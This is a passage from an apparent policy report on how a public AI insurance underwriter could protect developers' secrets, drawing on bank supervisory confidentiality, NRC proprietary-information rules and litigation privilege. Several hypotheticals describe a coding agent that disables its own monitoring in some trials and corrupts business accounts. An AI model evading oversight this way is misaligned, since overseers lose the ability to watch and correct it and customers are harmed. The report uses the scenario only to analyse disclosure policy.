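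Records that a developer writes for the underwriter raise a more serious problem. Under the bank rule, answers like those Anthropic gave METR would be CSI, even in the developer's own files. If one of these answers described a dangerous flaw, the developer might need permission to forward the answer to another company running the same software. A backstop statute should let developers share facts about a danger at any time, no matter which document they first appeared in.

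### Why a bank can't announce a good rating

An examination report is the property of the agency that issued it, as regulators reminded banks in the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve and the former Office of Thrift Supervision, 2005). The bank receives a copy but generally may not show it to outsiders or describe its findings to them without permission. Exceptions include the bank's directors, parent company, lawyers and auditors.

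When federal and state regulators examine a bank jointly, both own the report and the bank needs permission from both to disclose it, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), a Federal Reserve guide. The bank also needs permission before giving confidential supervisory information to a private litigant in response to a subpoena.

Even a bank with the top rating of 1 may not disclose it. If the best banks announced their ratings, the next-best would feel pressure to do the same, just as developers might open their files one after another to get lower premiums. Because no bank may announce its rating, depositors can't draw conclusions from a bank's silence.

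A public underwriter that wanted to keep its ratings secret would need a similar ban on developers disclosing them. The ban would hurt careful developers, who could not use a good rating to win customers. They could still publish their own test results, since those would be their business records.

### The bank examination privilege

A regulator can also resist demands for CSI in a lawsuit. American courts recognize a bank examination privilege, which protects a regulator's opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them. The leading case is a 1992 dispute over subpoenas from shareholders of the banking company Fleet/Norstar. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that supervision is a continuing exchange of comments and replies that works only if both sides communicate frankly.

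The privilege does not protect purely factual material. If it applied to AI, a plaintiff could probably obtain an examiner's note that an agent disabled its monitoring in 8 percent of trials. The examiner's opinion that the developer's managers did not take the problem seriously would be protected, at least initially.

A judge can override the privilege for good cause. Courts usually weigh how relevant the records are, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, what role the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid.

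Regulators can't replace this process with a rule of their own. In 1995 Procter & Gamble was suing Bankers Trust over losses on derivatives and wanted documents the bank had exchanged with the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's rules required banks to refuse such demands, even from a court. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Congress had not authorized the Federal Reserve to make a bank defy a court order. The Federal Reserve could assert the privilege, but a judge would decide whether it applied.

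The privilege protecting confidential supervisory information belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't waive it. The OCC would write this into its rules and add that sharing the information does not waive the privilege. Congress has separately allowed banks to give their own privileged documents to regulators without losing protection against anyone else.

Courts developed the bank examination privilege for bank supervision, so a public underwriter should not expect them to extend it to AI. The underwriter could claim the general privilege for internal government advice, but that would not cover a developer's replies. Congress would have to create an equivalent privilege, which might not reassure developers much if judges could override it.

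Suppose a faulty model costs 5,000 businesses $50 billion, and they sue the developer and ask for the underwriter's memos. The memos' relevance, the seriousness of the case, and the government's financial stake in the outcome would favor disclosure. The arguments for secrecy would be that the businesses could get the developer's own records instead, and that officials might write less frankly in future. The privilege would therefore probably be weakest after the worst accidents, which are the ones developers most fear being sued over.

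### How a premium can reveal a rating

The FDIC charges each bank a rate multiplied by an assessment base, which is roughly the bank's total assets minus its tangible equity. According to the Kansas City Fed, established community banks currently start at 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, set by a formula that uses financial data and supervisory ratings.

For banks with less than $10 billion in assets that have had FDIC insurance for at least five years, the CAMELS rating sets a minimum and a maximum initial assessment rate. The table shows these limits since 2023, when the FDIC raised every initial rate by 2 basis points in *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (FDIC).

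| CAMELS rating | Initial annual rate, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 8 to 32 |
| 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 |

Suppose a bank has $5 billion in assets and $500 million in tangible equity, so its assessment base is $4.5 billion. If a newspaper learned that the bank paid $11.25 million a year, anyone could divide that by the base and find a rate of 25 basis points. Before later adjustments, which are usually small, no bank rated 1 or 2 pays more than 18 basis points, so the rating must be 3, 4 or 5. If the bank paid $2.7 million, its rate would be 6 basis points and its rating would have to be 1 or 2.

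A rate between 8 and 18 basis points could belong to a bank rated 1, 2 or 3, but an outsider could narrow down the rating. The FDIC's formula, which LegalFix's *Section 327.16* reproduces, adds several weighted measures to a fixed amount. All but one of the measures are financial ratios that anyone can calculate from public reports. The remaining measure is an average of the bank's grades on the six parts of CAMELS.

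Suppose the bank's rate is 13.5 basis points, and an analyst calculates that the fixed amount and the public ratios account for 9 of them. The grades must account for the other 4.5. If each point on the average grade adds 1.5 basis points, the bank's average grade is 3.

The FDIC treats the part of a bank's risk assignment that reflects supervisors' judgments as confidential. The protection is imperfect, because many listed banks report their deposit insurance costs to shareholders, and analysts can use those figures to estimate the rate a bank pays.

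The inference would not change much if the FDIC adopted the lower rates it proposed in June 2026. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that initial rates would fall by 2 basis points for small banks and by 1 basis point for larger ones. The bands for small banks would all move down together, and a rate of 25 basis points would still rule out a rating of 1 or 2.

An AI underwriter could copy the FDIC's overlapping premium bands so that a leaked premium would not always reveal a developer's rating. But if two developers with different ratings can pay the same premium, the safer one gets less reward for its rating. The FDIC's formula reduces this problem by using public financial ratios, but AI safety has no comparable ratios.

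The FDIC also relies on ratings from other agencies. The OCC would let a national bank give CSI to the FDIC if the FDIC demands it to set premiums. The bank would have to notify the OCC, which could object within 15 days, and the FDIC could not pass the material on without the OCC's permission. A similar rule could give an AI underwriter the verifiers' reports that a developer files with the Commerce Department, so the underwriter would need to collect fewer raw records.

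### Private insurers and the 2005 advisory

Private insurers had also requested or required CAMELS ratings before selling banks directors and officers cover, which pays when somebody sues a company's managers. In their 2005 advisory, the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve and OTS responded by telling banks that the law prohibited them from complying and that unauthorized disclosure could be a crime. The agencies also asked the association of state insurance regulators to help stop the practice.

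The agencies suggested that insurers use public information instead, such as a bank's quarterly financial reports, securities filings, private credit ratings and any published enforcement orders. A private insurer therefore has to price a bank's cover without the rating that the government uses to price deposit insurance.

This difference is defensible because a private insurer might cancel a policy after a downgrade, and news of the cancellation could start the run that the secrecy was meant to prevent. The 2026 proposals don't list insurers among the permitted recipients of CSI either. The OCC's definition of a service provider excludes financial counterparties, a category that probably includes insurers.

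The rule would be harder to justify for AI, because private insurers may pay the first $500 million of a loss and need to assess the same developers as the government. Insurers would also have less public information to use instead, since developers don't file standard quarterly reports on the safety of their models. If insurers could learn nothing from the government's work, each might demand its own copies of a developer's secrets.

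One solution would be to let private insurers see the developer's own records, with its consent, but not the underwriter's rating. The insurers would then form their own judgments, which the underwriter could compare with its own. This would expose the records to more people, but a shared inspection, in which several insurers send one expert, would limit the number of copies.

### The FDIC and OCC proposals of 2026

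The FDIC and the OCC have both proposed letting banks share CSI more widely without asking first. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published in June, would replace a rule requiring banks to get prior approval for almost every disclosure. The FDIC found that it routinely approved many requests to disclose. The OCC issued its proposal in August. The table compares the main provisions of the two proposals.

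| Recipient or rule | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement | Allowed without a confidentiality agreement |
| Lawyers, auditors and other service providers | Allowed with an agreement | Allowed with an agreement if the provider is a US company with a business need; the bank keeps a log |
| Shareholder owning more than half the bank | Allowed with an agreement | Under consideration |
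| Senior executives the bank hopes to hire | After a job offer, with an agreement | During interviews, one candidate at a time, with an agreement and board approval |
| Possible merger partners | Other insured banks, normally up to three in five years, with an agreement | Partners in good-faith talks, up to three per transaction, with an agreement |
| Nonprofit organizations | Under consideration | For anonymous pooled research or advocacy, with an agreement |
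| Records at least 25 years old | The bank may disclose them unless the FDIC objects, subject to privacy and trade-secret law | The OCC releases them under FOIA unless an exemption applies and it has good cause to withhold them |

The OCC's explanation puts the limit at three merger partners, although Simpson Thacher reads the text as allowing only two.

Under both proposals, a confidentiality agreement must be in writing and governed by American law. It must limit how the recipient uses the information, restrict access to people who need it, and let the agency sue to enforce it. The OCC would also require the recipient to return or destroy the information afterward, and the agreement would have to ensure that the OCC learned of any violation. A service provider would have to accept the OCC's enforcement powers as if it were the bank itself. Simpson Thacher warns that this could make it harder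 for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

These agreements protect the regulator's information while others hold it. In an AI backstop, the greater danger would be that the developer's secrets leak while the underwriter or its contractors hold them. The contractors' agreements should therefore let the developer sue too.

The OCC's conditions for mergers also address pressure on examiners. A possible partner would have to promise not to mention CSI in any agreement with the bank. Otherwise, a $2 billion merger might depend on the bank receiving a rating of 2, and the examiners would know that a 3 could stop it. Investors might also make a $10 billion investment in an AI developer conditional on a good rating from the underwriter. The pressure could be worse in AI because there are few developers and each is large. A ban on such conditions would be easy to copy.

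Only the OCC would remove its rule's references to criminal penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). These references are based on section 641 of the federal criminal code, which punishes the theft of government property. The OCC argues that the threat of criminal penalties discourages lawful sharing, that only the Justice Department can prosecute, and that recent court decisions make it less clear when section 641 covers leaked information. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

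In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that a government agency's confidential plans for Medicare payments were not property or a "thing of value" under several fraud and theft laws. The decision suggests that an AI statute should not rely on treating the underwriter's information as government property. The statute could instead create a specific offense of knowingly disclosing a developer's information without permission, with an exception for warnings about danger.

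The OCC also proposes to narrow its claim of ownership. It would own the non-public information it holds, but it would own information held elsewhere only to the extent that its rules restrict further disclosure. A developer would probably want a statute to add that the developer's secrets remain its property when the underwriter holds a copy.

Neither proposal appears to be final. Comments on both were due by October 5, 2026, and *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) still described the OCC's as a proposal on October 19. A November 27 newsletter from the law firm DLA Piper, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), lists other final banking rules but not these two, which is weaker evidence because a newsletter can leave things out.

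### How long the secrecy should last

The agencies chose 25 years because they expect the reasons for secrecy to weaken by then. The OCC notes that most of the people involved will have left their jobs and that most criticisms will no longer apply to the bank. It has asked the public whether another period would be better.

European law uses a much shorter period for business secrets. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a fraudulent German investment firm, and asked the German financial regulator for its file on the firm. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it isn't public and its release would probably harm the company, someone else or the system of supervision.

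The court also held that authorities must judge confidentiality when they receive the request, regardless of how the information was originally labelled. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, but a company can keep them protected for longer if it shows that they are still essential to its commercial position or someone else's. The five-year presumption doesn't apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as the regulator's supervisory methods.

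Five years seems a better starting point than 25 for most AI business secrets. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone kept doubling about every four months, it would double about 15 times in five years. Details of how a developer tuned a model it no longer sells would then be unlikely to help a rival much.

But some methods stay valuable for longer. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and most large language models still use it. If it had stayed secret for five years, it would still have been commercially important. The European exception would cover a case like that, and it puts the burden on the company, which can best explain why an old method still matters.

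Confidentiality for information about attacks should not expire on a fixed date. A prompt that makes a model explain how to cultivate a pathogen might work on another company's model years later, and the explanation would still be accurate. The underwriter could review such records every few years and release only those it judged harmless.

Five years would also suit the underwriter's own ratings, because the developer would probably have replaced the rated models several times by then. Some engineers whose comments influenced a rating might still work for the developer, though, so the underwriter should remove names and identifying remarks before releasing the rating.

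### Candor, bank runs and Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators give two main reasons for keeping supervisory information confidential. Banks and examiners will speak more frankly if they expect privacy, and bad news about a bank could drive away its customers or start a run. The OCC accepts both reasons but argues that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality. In its view, the rules make it harder for the public to understand how the agency supervises banks and to hold it accountable.

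Secrecy can hide problems, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with ratings and letters to the bank that it would normally have kept confidential. The Federal Reserve's rules allow it to release its non-public information whenever this is "necessary or appropriate" to the exercise of its authority, according to CustomsMobile's *Authority, purpose, and scope*.

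The records showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had rated its handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory, although losses on its bonds from rising interest rates were central to its failure. They planned to lower that rating, but the bank failed first. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix its problems quickly enough.

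Under a 25-year rule alone, the public would have waited until 2047 for the letters examiners sent in 2022. The release showed outsiders that supervisors had found many of the problems but still acted too slowly. This supports the criticism that secrecy can shield weak supervision.

The release doesn't show that publishing the ratings earlier would have saved the bank. Its bond losses were already visible in its public accounts, and few depositors reacted until the bank announced a sale of securities at a loss. If the ratings had been public in 2022, depositors might have pressed the bank to change course, or they might have started the run sooner. The release also doesn't show whether publicity reduces candor, because Silicon Valley Bank no longer had independent managers who could become more guarded. Examiners and managers at other banks may have become more careful about what they wrote,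 but this would be hard to measure.

The argument about runs mostly does not apply to AI developers, because they have no depositors racing to withdraw their money before it runs out. A bad rating could still frighten investors and leave a heavily indebted developer unable to pay its retention or its share of the industry pool. The underwriter could address that risk by requiring the developer to set money aside, without keeping the rating confidential indefinitely.

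The argument about candor applies better to AI insurance, especially to an engineer's doubts about a safeguard that passed its tests. It supports protecting interviews and informal answers more strongly than protecting test results, and gives some support to protecting examiners' draft opinions.

The risk of attack is a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than in banking. If a rating showed that one developer had unusually weak protection for its model weights, thieves would know where to look. This justifies keeping the details secret until the developer has fixed the problem, but most ratings could safely become public later.

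The case for eventual disclosure is stronger in AI than in banking because there would be few insurance claims. More than 500 American banks have failed since 2000, so researchers with access to the old ratings can check whether those ratings predicted failure. Researchers could rarely check AI ratings this way, so outside experts would need to see the reasoning behind them.

Banking law also requires disclosure after costly failures. When a bank's collapse causes a loss of more than $50 million to the FDIC's insurance fund, the inspector general of the bank's regulator must generally report within six months on what went wrong, including any failures of supervision. The public can obtain the report. An AI statute could require a similar report whenever the government's layer paid a claim. Because payouts would be rare, it could also require one after a serious near miss, such as the Hugging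 Face attack.

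## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles proprietary information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a more detailed procedure for protecting companies' secrets than bank regulators do, since bank regulators mostly protect their own opinions of a company. A reactor designer may have to give the NRC the results of fuel tests that took years and would save a rival the same work, but people living near the reactor will want to know why the NRC approved it. The NRC uses the term "proprietary information" for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, such as these test results.

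The NRC's procedure for handling proprietary information is in section 2.390 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* reproduces the version in force in July 2026, which the NRC has since taken steps to revise.

### Marks, affidavits and public versions

A company has to request protection when it submits a document. It must label the first page, and every page that contains a secret, with a word such as "proprietary", and give the reason beside each passage. The NRC has no duty to search an unmarked document for secrets and may publish it. The NRC's *Availability of Official Records* (2003), which introduced these requirements, accepted brackets around the secret passages and said the agency would not penalize a company for slightly different wording.

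The company must also supply an affidavit, a sworn statement that identifies each passage it wants withheld, gives the legal basis for withholding it and describes the specific harm that release would cause. An officer or senior manager whom the company has assigned to review the information must sign it. If the information belongs to someone else, the owner signs instead. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that submitted an outside evaluator's private test questions would need an affidavit from the evaluator.

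Requiring a named executive to swear to the reasons for confidentiality should discourage a company from marking everything as proprietary. It won't stop all exaggeration, because a prediction of harm is hard to disprove.

Under Section 2.390, the company should put the secret material in a separate document as far as possible. The NRC's environmental rules, at 10 CFR 51.16, also call for a summary without the secrets. Reactor vendors often file two versions of a technical report, one complete and one with the bracketed passages blanked out. Westinghouse prints small letters beside its brackets that refer to reasons in the affidavit, such as that the passage reveals a process that gives it an advantage over competitors, or information about costs. In a redacted AI safety report, the same system would show readers whether a missing passage described a training method.

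### What the NRC weighs

The NRC first decides whether the information is proprietary. It considers four factors:

- whether the owner has kept the information confidential;
- whether the owner customarily keeps that type of information confidential, and has a rational basis for doing so;
- whether the company sent the information, and the NRC received it, in confidence;
- whether the information is available from public sources.

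The NRC doesn't ask for a rational basis if the company volunteered the information, a distinction it adopted to follow the Critical Mass ruling.

Until November 2025, the NRC also considered a fifth factor, whether release would probably cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. To judge this, it looked at how valuable the information was, how much the owner had spent developing it and how easily others could duplicate it. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed this factor because the Supreme Court had rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019.

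The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) that harm still matters. The 2025 change kept both the affidavit's statement of harm and a second decision in which the NRC weighs competitive concerns. Morgan Lewis suggests that companies may still want to explain the competitive harm, especially where it isn't obvious.

In that second decision, the NRC asks whether the public's right to know the basis and effects of a proposed action outweighs the company's interest in protecting its competitive position. If it does, the NRC can release the information even if it is a trade secret. The NRC counts only the public's interest in understanding what the government is doing, so a resident who wanted to know why the agency trusted a new cooling system would have a relevant interest, but an engineer who wanted to use the vendor's data in another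 project would not.

Some commenters on a 2001 draft of the marking requirements objected that Congress had already struck this balance when it wrote FOIA's Exemption 4. In 2003 the NRC replied that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. A criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, does forbid officials to release business secrets without legal authority. The NRC maintains that its balancing rule supplies that authority, because the agency issued the rule under the Atomic Energy Act, and one purpose of that act is to spread unclassified technical information.

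The NRC also said that it had "rarely, if ever" released proprietary information over a company's objection. It usually negotiates, and the company agrees to a version that omits the real secrets but explains enough for the public to follow the decision. This description is the agency's own and is more than 20 years old, but it suggests that the power to release information works mainly as a bargaining tool, by giving companies a reason to drop their weaker claims of confidentiality.

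A public underwriter would need similar authority from Congress to have the same bargaining power. This would probably alarm developers. A statute could reassure them by limiting the balancing test to information that the underwriter had relied on to offer, refuse or price cover, and by exempting descriptions of flaws that attackers could use.

### After the decision

If the NRC agrees to withhold a document, it notifies the company. It can still show the document to its contractors and to other government officials under a protective agreement, and to parties in a licensing hearing under a protective order. It can also make as many copies as its official work requires. An AI statute should be stricter about copies, since a training method is easier to steal and use than a reactor design.

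Under the NRC's *Freedom of Information Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect in March, a company's confidentiality designation expires after 10 years unless the company requests and justifies a longer period. After expiry, the company could lose some of its assurance that the NRC would consult it before releasing the document, though the document probably wouldn't become public automatically, since Exemption 4 could still apply. A public underwriter could use the same arrangement but set the limit at five years for most AI business secrets.

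If the NRC refuses protection, it must give the company its reasons and the date it will publish the document. That date must be a reasonable time away, so that the company has a chance to object. The period was 30 days until 2003, when the NRC dropped the fixed period so that it could move faster on urgent decisions.

The NRC doesn't return a document after refusing to protect it. In 2003 it described its policy as returning such documents on request, with some exceptions, so a company that wants its document back would be wise to ask before the NRC decides. The NRC can refuse that request if the document:

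- forms part of the basis for an official decision;
- went to an advisory committee;
- came up in an open meeting;
- is the subject of a FOIA request;
- came from an investigation by the NRC's Office of Investigations.

A competitor could therefore prevent the NRC from returning a document to the company by requesting it under FOIA the day after the company submits it, even though the NRC might still withhold the document from the competitor.

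If the NRC finds that it didn't need a confidential document, it returns the document. This would be a good rule for AI, because a developer's lawyers might otherwise send the underwriter thousands of irrelevant pages, each of which could leak.

Some commenters on the 2001 draft asked the NRC to read documents informally and decide whether to protect them before they became agency records, so that a company could withdraw any document the NRC wouldn't protect. The NRC refused in 2003 because a document submitted in the normal course of business becomes an agency record as soon as the agency has it. It cited a 1990 case in which a federal judge called a similar procedure at the Food and Drug Administration "nothing more than an attempt to get around the FOIA". A public underwriter that offered AI developers this kind of informal review could expect the same objection.

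The NRC is now rewriting many of its rules under a May 2025 executive order that aims to expand nuclear power. In August 2026 it proposed another revision of section 2.390 to match the removal of the competitive-harm factor. It described the changes as administrative and said they would keep the existing balance between secrecy and openness. At the same time it issued them as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes an agency expects nobody to oppose. According to NRC (2026), that rule was to take effect on October 26 unless the NRC received significant objections by September 10.

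The NRC treated the November 2025 and March 2026 changes as procedural, so it didn't ask for public comments. A developer whose secrets might stay in a government file for decades would have reason to want the main protections in a statute, because the underwriter couldn't change a statute by itself.

### Security secrets

Some nuclear information would help a saboteur, whether or not it has commercial value. Safeguards Information is unclassified detail about how a plant protects itself and its nuclear material, such as plans for responding to an armed attack. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC restrict this information if its release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. The act requires the NRC to use the minimum restrictions needed.

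The two kinds of information have different rules.

| Question | Proprietary information | Safeguards Information |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read it? | NRC staff, and others under protective agreements or orders | People who need it for their work and have generally passed a background check with fingerprints |
| May the company publish it? | Yes, if it owns the information | No |
| May the NRC release it after weighing the public interest? | Yes | No, but the NRC can remove the designation if the information no longer qualifies |
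| What is the penalty for unauthorized disclosure? | For federal officials, up to a year in prison | For anyone, civil fines or up to two years in prison for a willful violation, and up to 20 years if the person intended to harm the United States |

The NRC keeps this separation when it gives outsiders access to files. In a 2008 notice about people who needed confidential material to request a licensing hearing, the NRC listed Safeguards Information separately from proprietary and other security-related information.

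A plant's physical protection measures can be sensitive without qualifying as Safeguards Information, and section 2.390 treats records about them as commercial information. NRC's *Protection of Sensitive Information* explains that the agency protects physical and cyber security information without requiring an affidavit. An AI underwriter might want to copy this approach, since Exemption 4 covers commercial harm but not danger to the public. But a court wouldn't have to accept an agency's decision to call a security problem commercial, so it would be safer for Congress to create a separate category for AI.

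The rules for security information may also change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would remove duplicate requirements for protecting classified information. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, the wider proposal also covers safeguards and information handling. The NRC could loosen its own procedures, but only Congress could repeal section 147.

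An AI developer's file needs a similar separation. It might contain both a training method that makes a coding agent better at long tasks and instructions that make the agent disable its own monitoring. If the method leaked, the developer would lose money to a competitor, whereas attackers could use leaked instructions against every business that ran the agent.

If the underwriter used a single set of rules, it would protect either the instructions or the training method badly. Under the commercial rules, a contractor could read the instructions after signing an agreement, and an official could release them in the public interest. If the rules were as strict as those for Safeguards Information, the economists who set the premium might need background checks to read about the training method, which would slow their work and do little for public safety.

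A ban on disclosure as strict as the nuclear one would be dangerous for AI, because a developer might have to warn thousands of customers about a flaw within hours. The statute would need an exception for such warnings.

If security secrets had a separate category that required no affidavit and that the underwriter could never release in the public interest, developers would be tempted to classify an embarrassing failure rate as a security secret. The underwriter should therefore decide what qualifies, after asking the developer how an attacker could use the passage. Knowing that an agent fails in 8 percent of trials would help an attacker little compared with having the instructions that cause the failure.

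### Reading documents without keeping them

The NRC can also avoid collecting secrets. When its staff review a license application, they often audit the supporting calculations in an electronic reading room, a website that the applicant runs. The agreed audit plan typically bars staff from downloading or removing the documents. Afterward, staff write a summary of what they examined.

If the NRC relies on a document to reach its decision, it expects the applicant to submit the relevant information formally. An audit therefore reduces the material the NRC collects but does not eliminate it. Similarly, an AI underwriter might read 300 evaluation reports in a developer's reading room and request only 12 pages, which would then go through the marking and affidavit process.

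A reading room seems legally stronger than the trial reading that the NRC rejected in 2003, because the documents stay in the applicant's possession. The *Forsham* decision supports that view, although a court might be less sympathetic if the underwriter read everything on a screen and kept nothing to explain its decision. A reading room also needs strong computer security. The developer may be able to see which documents the staff open, so if an inspector spent two days on one incident, the developer could infer that it worried the underwriter.

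The NRC has a similar arrangement with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, using teams that include employees of other nuclear companies. It gives the plant's managers a detailed report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5, and keeps both from the public.

Under an agreement with the NRC, INPO shares information about accidents and equipment failures, and NRC staff can read INPO's plant evaluations. The NRC doesn't normally keep copies of the evaluations. In its public inspection reports, the NRC often notes that inspectors read INPO's latest evaluation of a plant to see whether it matched the NRC's view and whether it revealed any safety problems that needed more work. The public can therefore learn that the NRC read the evaluation, but not what INPO found.

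Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, also uses INPO's work. It insures them against damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns, but not against injuries to the public, which fall under Price-Anderson. According to public accounts, many of them from the industry, NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The weight it gives those ratings doesn't appear to be public, and NEIL also sends its own inspectors, so outsiders can't tell how much a bad rating costs a plant.

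NEIL's method is attractive for an AI backstop because an insurer can use a rating without holding all the records behind it. But once a rating affects a premium, managers have a reason to tell the reviewers less. The nuclear industry seems to have coped with this problem. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have usually produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Plants that run reliably are often well managed in other ways. It's hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the NRC's rules, the plants' owners and the electricity market all changed over the same period.

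The comparison with AI is also imperfect because AI developers compete directly, while nuclear companies rarely compete for the same customers. An engineer from one nuclear plant can therefore study another's mistakes without doing its owner much commercial harm, but an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent reviewers instead of borrowing them from rival developers.

An agency that keeps no copy of the records it reviews cannot check its work later. Suppose the underwriter's staff read an incident log in 2027 and set a premium, and a catastrophe follows in 2031. The developer insists it had disclosed the flaw that caused the catastrophe. The staff who read the log have left, their notes don't mention the flaw, and the developer has changed its record-keeping system. If the developer is lying, the underwriter may be unable to prove it, and an inspector general may be unable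 to tell whether the underwriter missed a warning.

The NRC also can't easily compare records from different years or companies, because its inspectors can use only what they wrote down or remember. INPO keeps its evaluations, so it can look for a problem that has appeared at several plants over a decade.

An AI underwriter could recover part of this by recording a cryptographic hash of each file it reads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the developer had to keep the original for as long as claims were possible, the underwriter could later confirm that a file was the one it had read. The hash wouldn't show that the file was complete or accurate when the underwriter read it, and it would be useless if the developer destroyed the original.

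A third party could store a copy to guard against that. But FOIA covers records that a contractor manages for an agency, so the developer should hire the third party, rather than the underwriter. Their agreement should let the underwriter see the file again only for a claim or an investigation.

### Redacting a two-page evaluation

Suppose a developer applies for cover and submits a two-page summary of tests on a new coding agent. The tests measured how often the agent disabled its monitoring when the monitoring slowed it down. Under rules like the NRC's, with a separate category for security secrets, the developer might divide the summary as follows.

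| Passage | Mark in the full version | What the public version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, test dates and purpose | None | Everything |
| Computing power used in training, which the developer has already published | None | Everything |
| A new reward used in training, and the weight given to it | Trade secret | That the developer changed how it rewards long tasks |
| An outside evaluator's test scenarios | Confidential commercial information | That the evaluator ran 400 trials |
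| The result, 32 failures in 400 trials | Confidential commercial information | Empty brackets |
| Instructions that reliably cause the failure | Security-sensitive, in a separate annex | That an annex exists |
| Names of two engineers | Personal privacy | "Two engineers" |

The developer's vice president for research would sign the affidavit. She would state that the company has never published the training reward, that only 30 employees can see it, that AI companies normally keep such details secret, that the company sent it in confidence, and that it appears in no paper or patent. She would also explain that disclosure would harm the company because it spent five months and $20 million on experiments to find a weight that worked, and a competitor that knew the weight could skip most of them.

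The evaluator would sign its own affidavit for the test scenarios. It would explain that it sells the same tests to several developers, and that publication would ruin the tests because developers could train their models to pass them.

The two engineers' names would need a marking but no affidavit. The annex would need only a short explanation of how an attacker could use the instructions and when the developer expected to fix the flaw.

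The vice president would have more difficulty with the failure rate. She could truthfully state that the company had kept it private and that customers comparing products might choose a competitor that had published nothing. The underwriter would probably accept that the figure is proprietary because it satisfies all four factors.

But the figure might not stay confidential after the second decision. If the underwriter had raised the premium because of the 8 percent failure rate, the public couldn't understand the increase without some idea of that rate.

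If the underwriter followed the NRC's stated practice, it would look for a compromise, such as publishing that the agent failed in 5 to 10 percent of trials, or publishing the exact figure after the repair. If it and the developer couldn't agree, the underwriter could refuse protection and set a publication date. The developer could no longer withdraw the summary, because the premium would already depend on it.

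## Limiting the use of incident records in lawsuits and enforcement

A plaintiff who can't obtain an incident report under FOIA can demand it in a lawsuit. FOIA's exemptions let an agency refuse a request from the public, but courts have generally held that the exemptions don't create a privilege in litigation. In federal court, discovery covers any relevant, unprivileged document if the demand is proportionate to the case. The plaintiff can request the report from the developer, which FOIA doesn't cover, or subpoena the underwriter.

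A judge can order the plaintiff's lawyers to keep a developer's information secret. This works fairly well for a training method, which the plaintiff rarely needs outside the case. It protects the developer less when the information is an accident report, because the developer mainly fears that the jury will read it.

The Supreme Court exposed a similar gap in 1961. Federal law barred the Census Bureau from sharing the reports that companies filed with it, so the Federal Trade Commission demanded the copies that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept. The Court made the company hand them over because the law restricted only the officials who received the reports. Congress protected companies' own copies the next year. A backstop statute that protected only the underwriter's copy would leave developers' own copies exposed in the same way.

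Developers have some reason to worry about juries. CSIS cites a count by the insurer Testudo Global in which the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. CSIS's examples include copyright claims as well as a suit over a teenager's suicide, so the count covers more than accident litigation.

### How an incident report can lose its privilege

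Suppose a developer's coding agent corrupts the accounts of 200 businesses on March 1. The developer's lawyers hire a forensic firm, which reports on March 20 that the agent had disabled its monitoring and that an engineer had warned about the flaw in January. In April the underwriter asks for the report before renewing the developer's cover. In July a business that lost $10 million sues.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to experts a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. Under the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision, the developer could refuse to reveal what the engineer told its lawyers, but the engineer would have to say whether she knew of the flaw in January.

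The report may lack protection even before the underwriter sees it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that courts look at who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what work they did and how widely the company circulated their report. If the developer's engineers used the report to repair the agent, a judge might find that it served an ordinary business purpose.

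Routine records have even less protection. After hackers breached the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, the company tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The judge ruled that the audits were a normal business function and that putting lawyers in charge didn't make them privileged. A judge would probably treat a developer's pre-release evaluations the same way, which means that much of the developer file is probably not privileged to begin with.

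Sharing a privileged forensic report could end its protection. Disclosure to an outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because usually only disclosure to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass the document to one, waives it.

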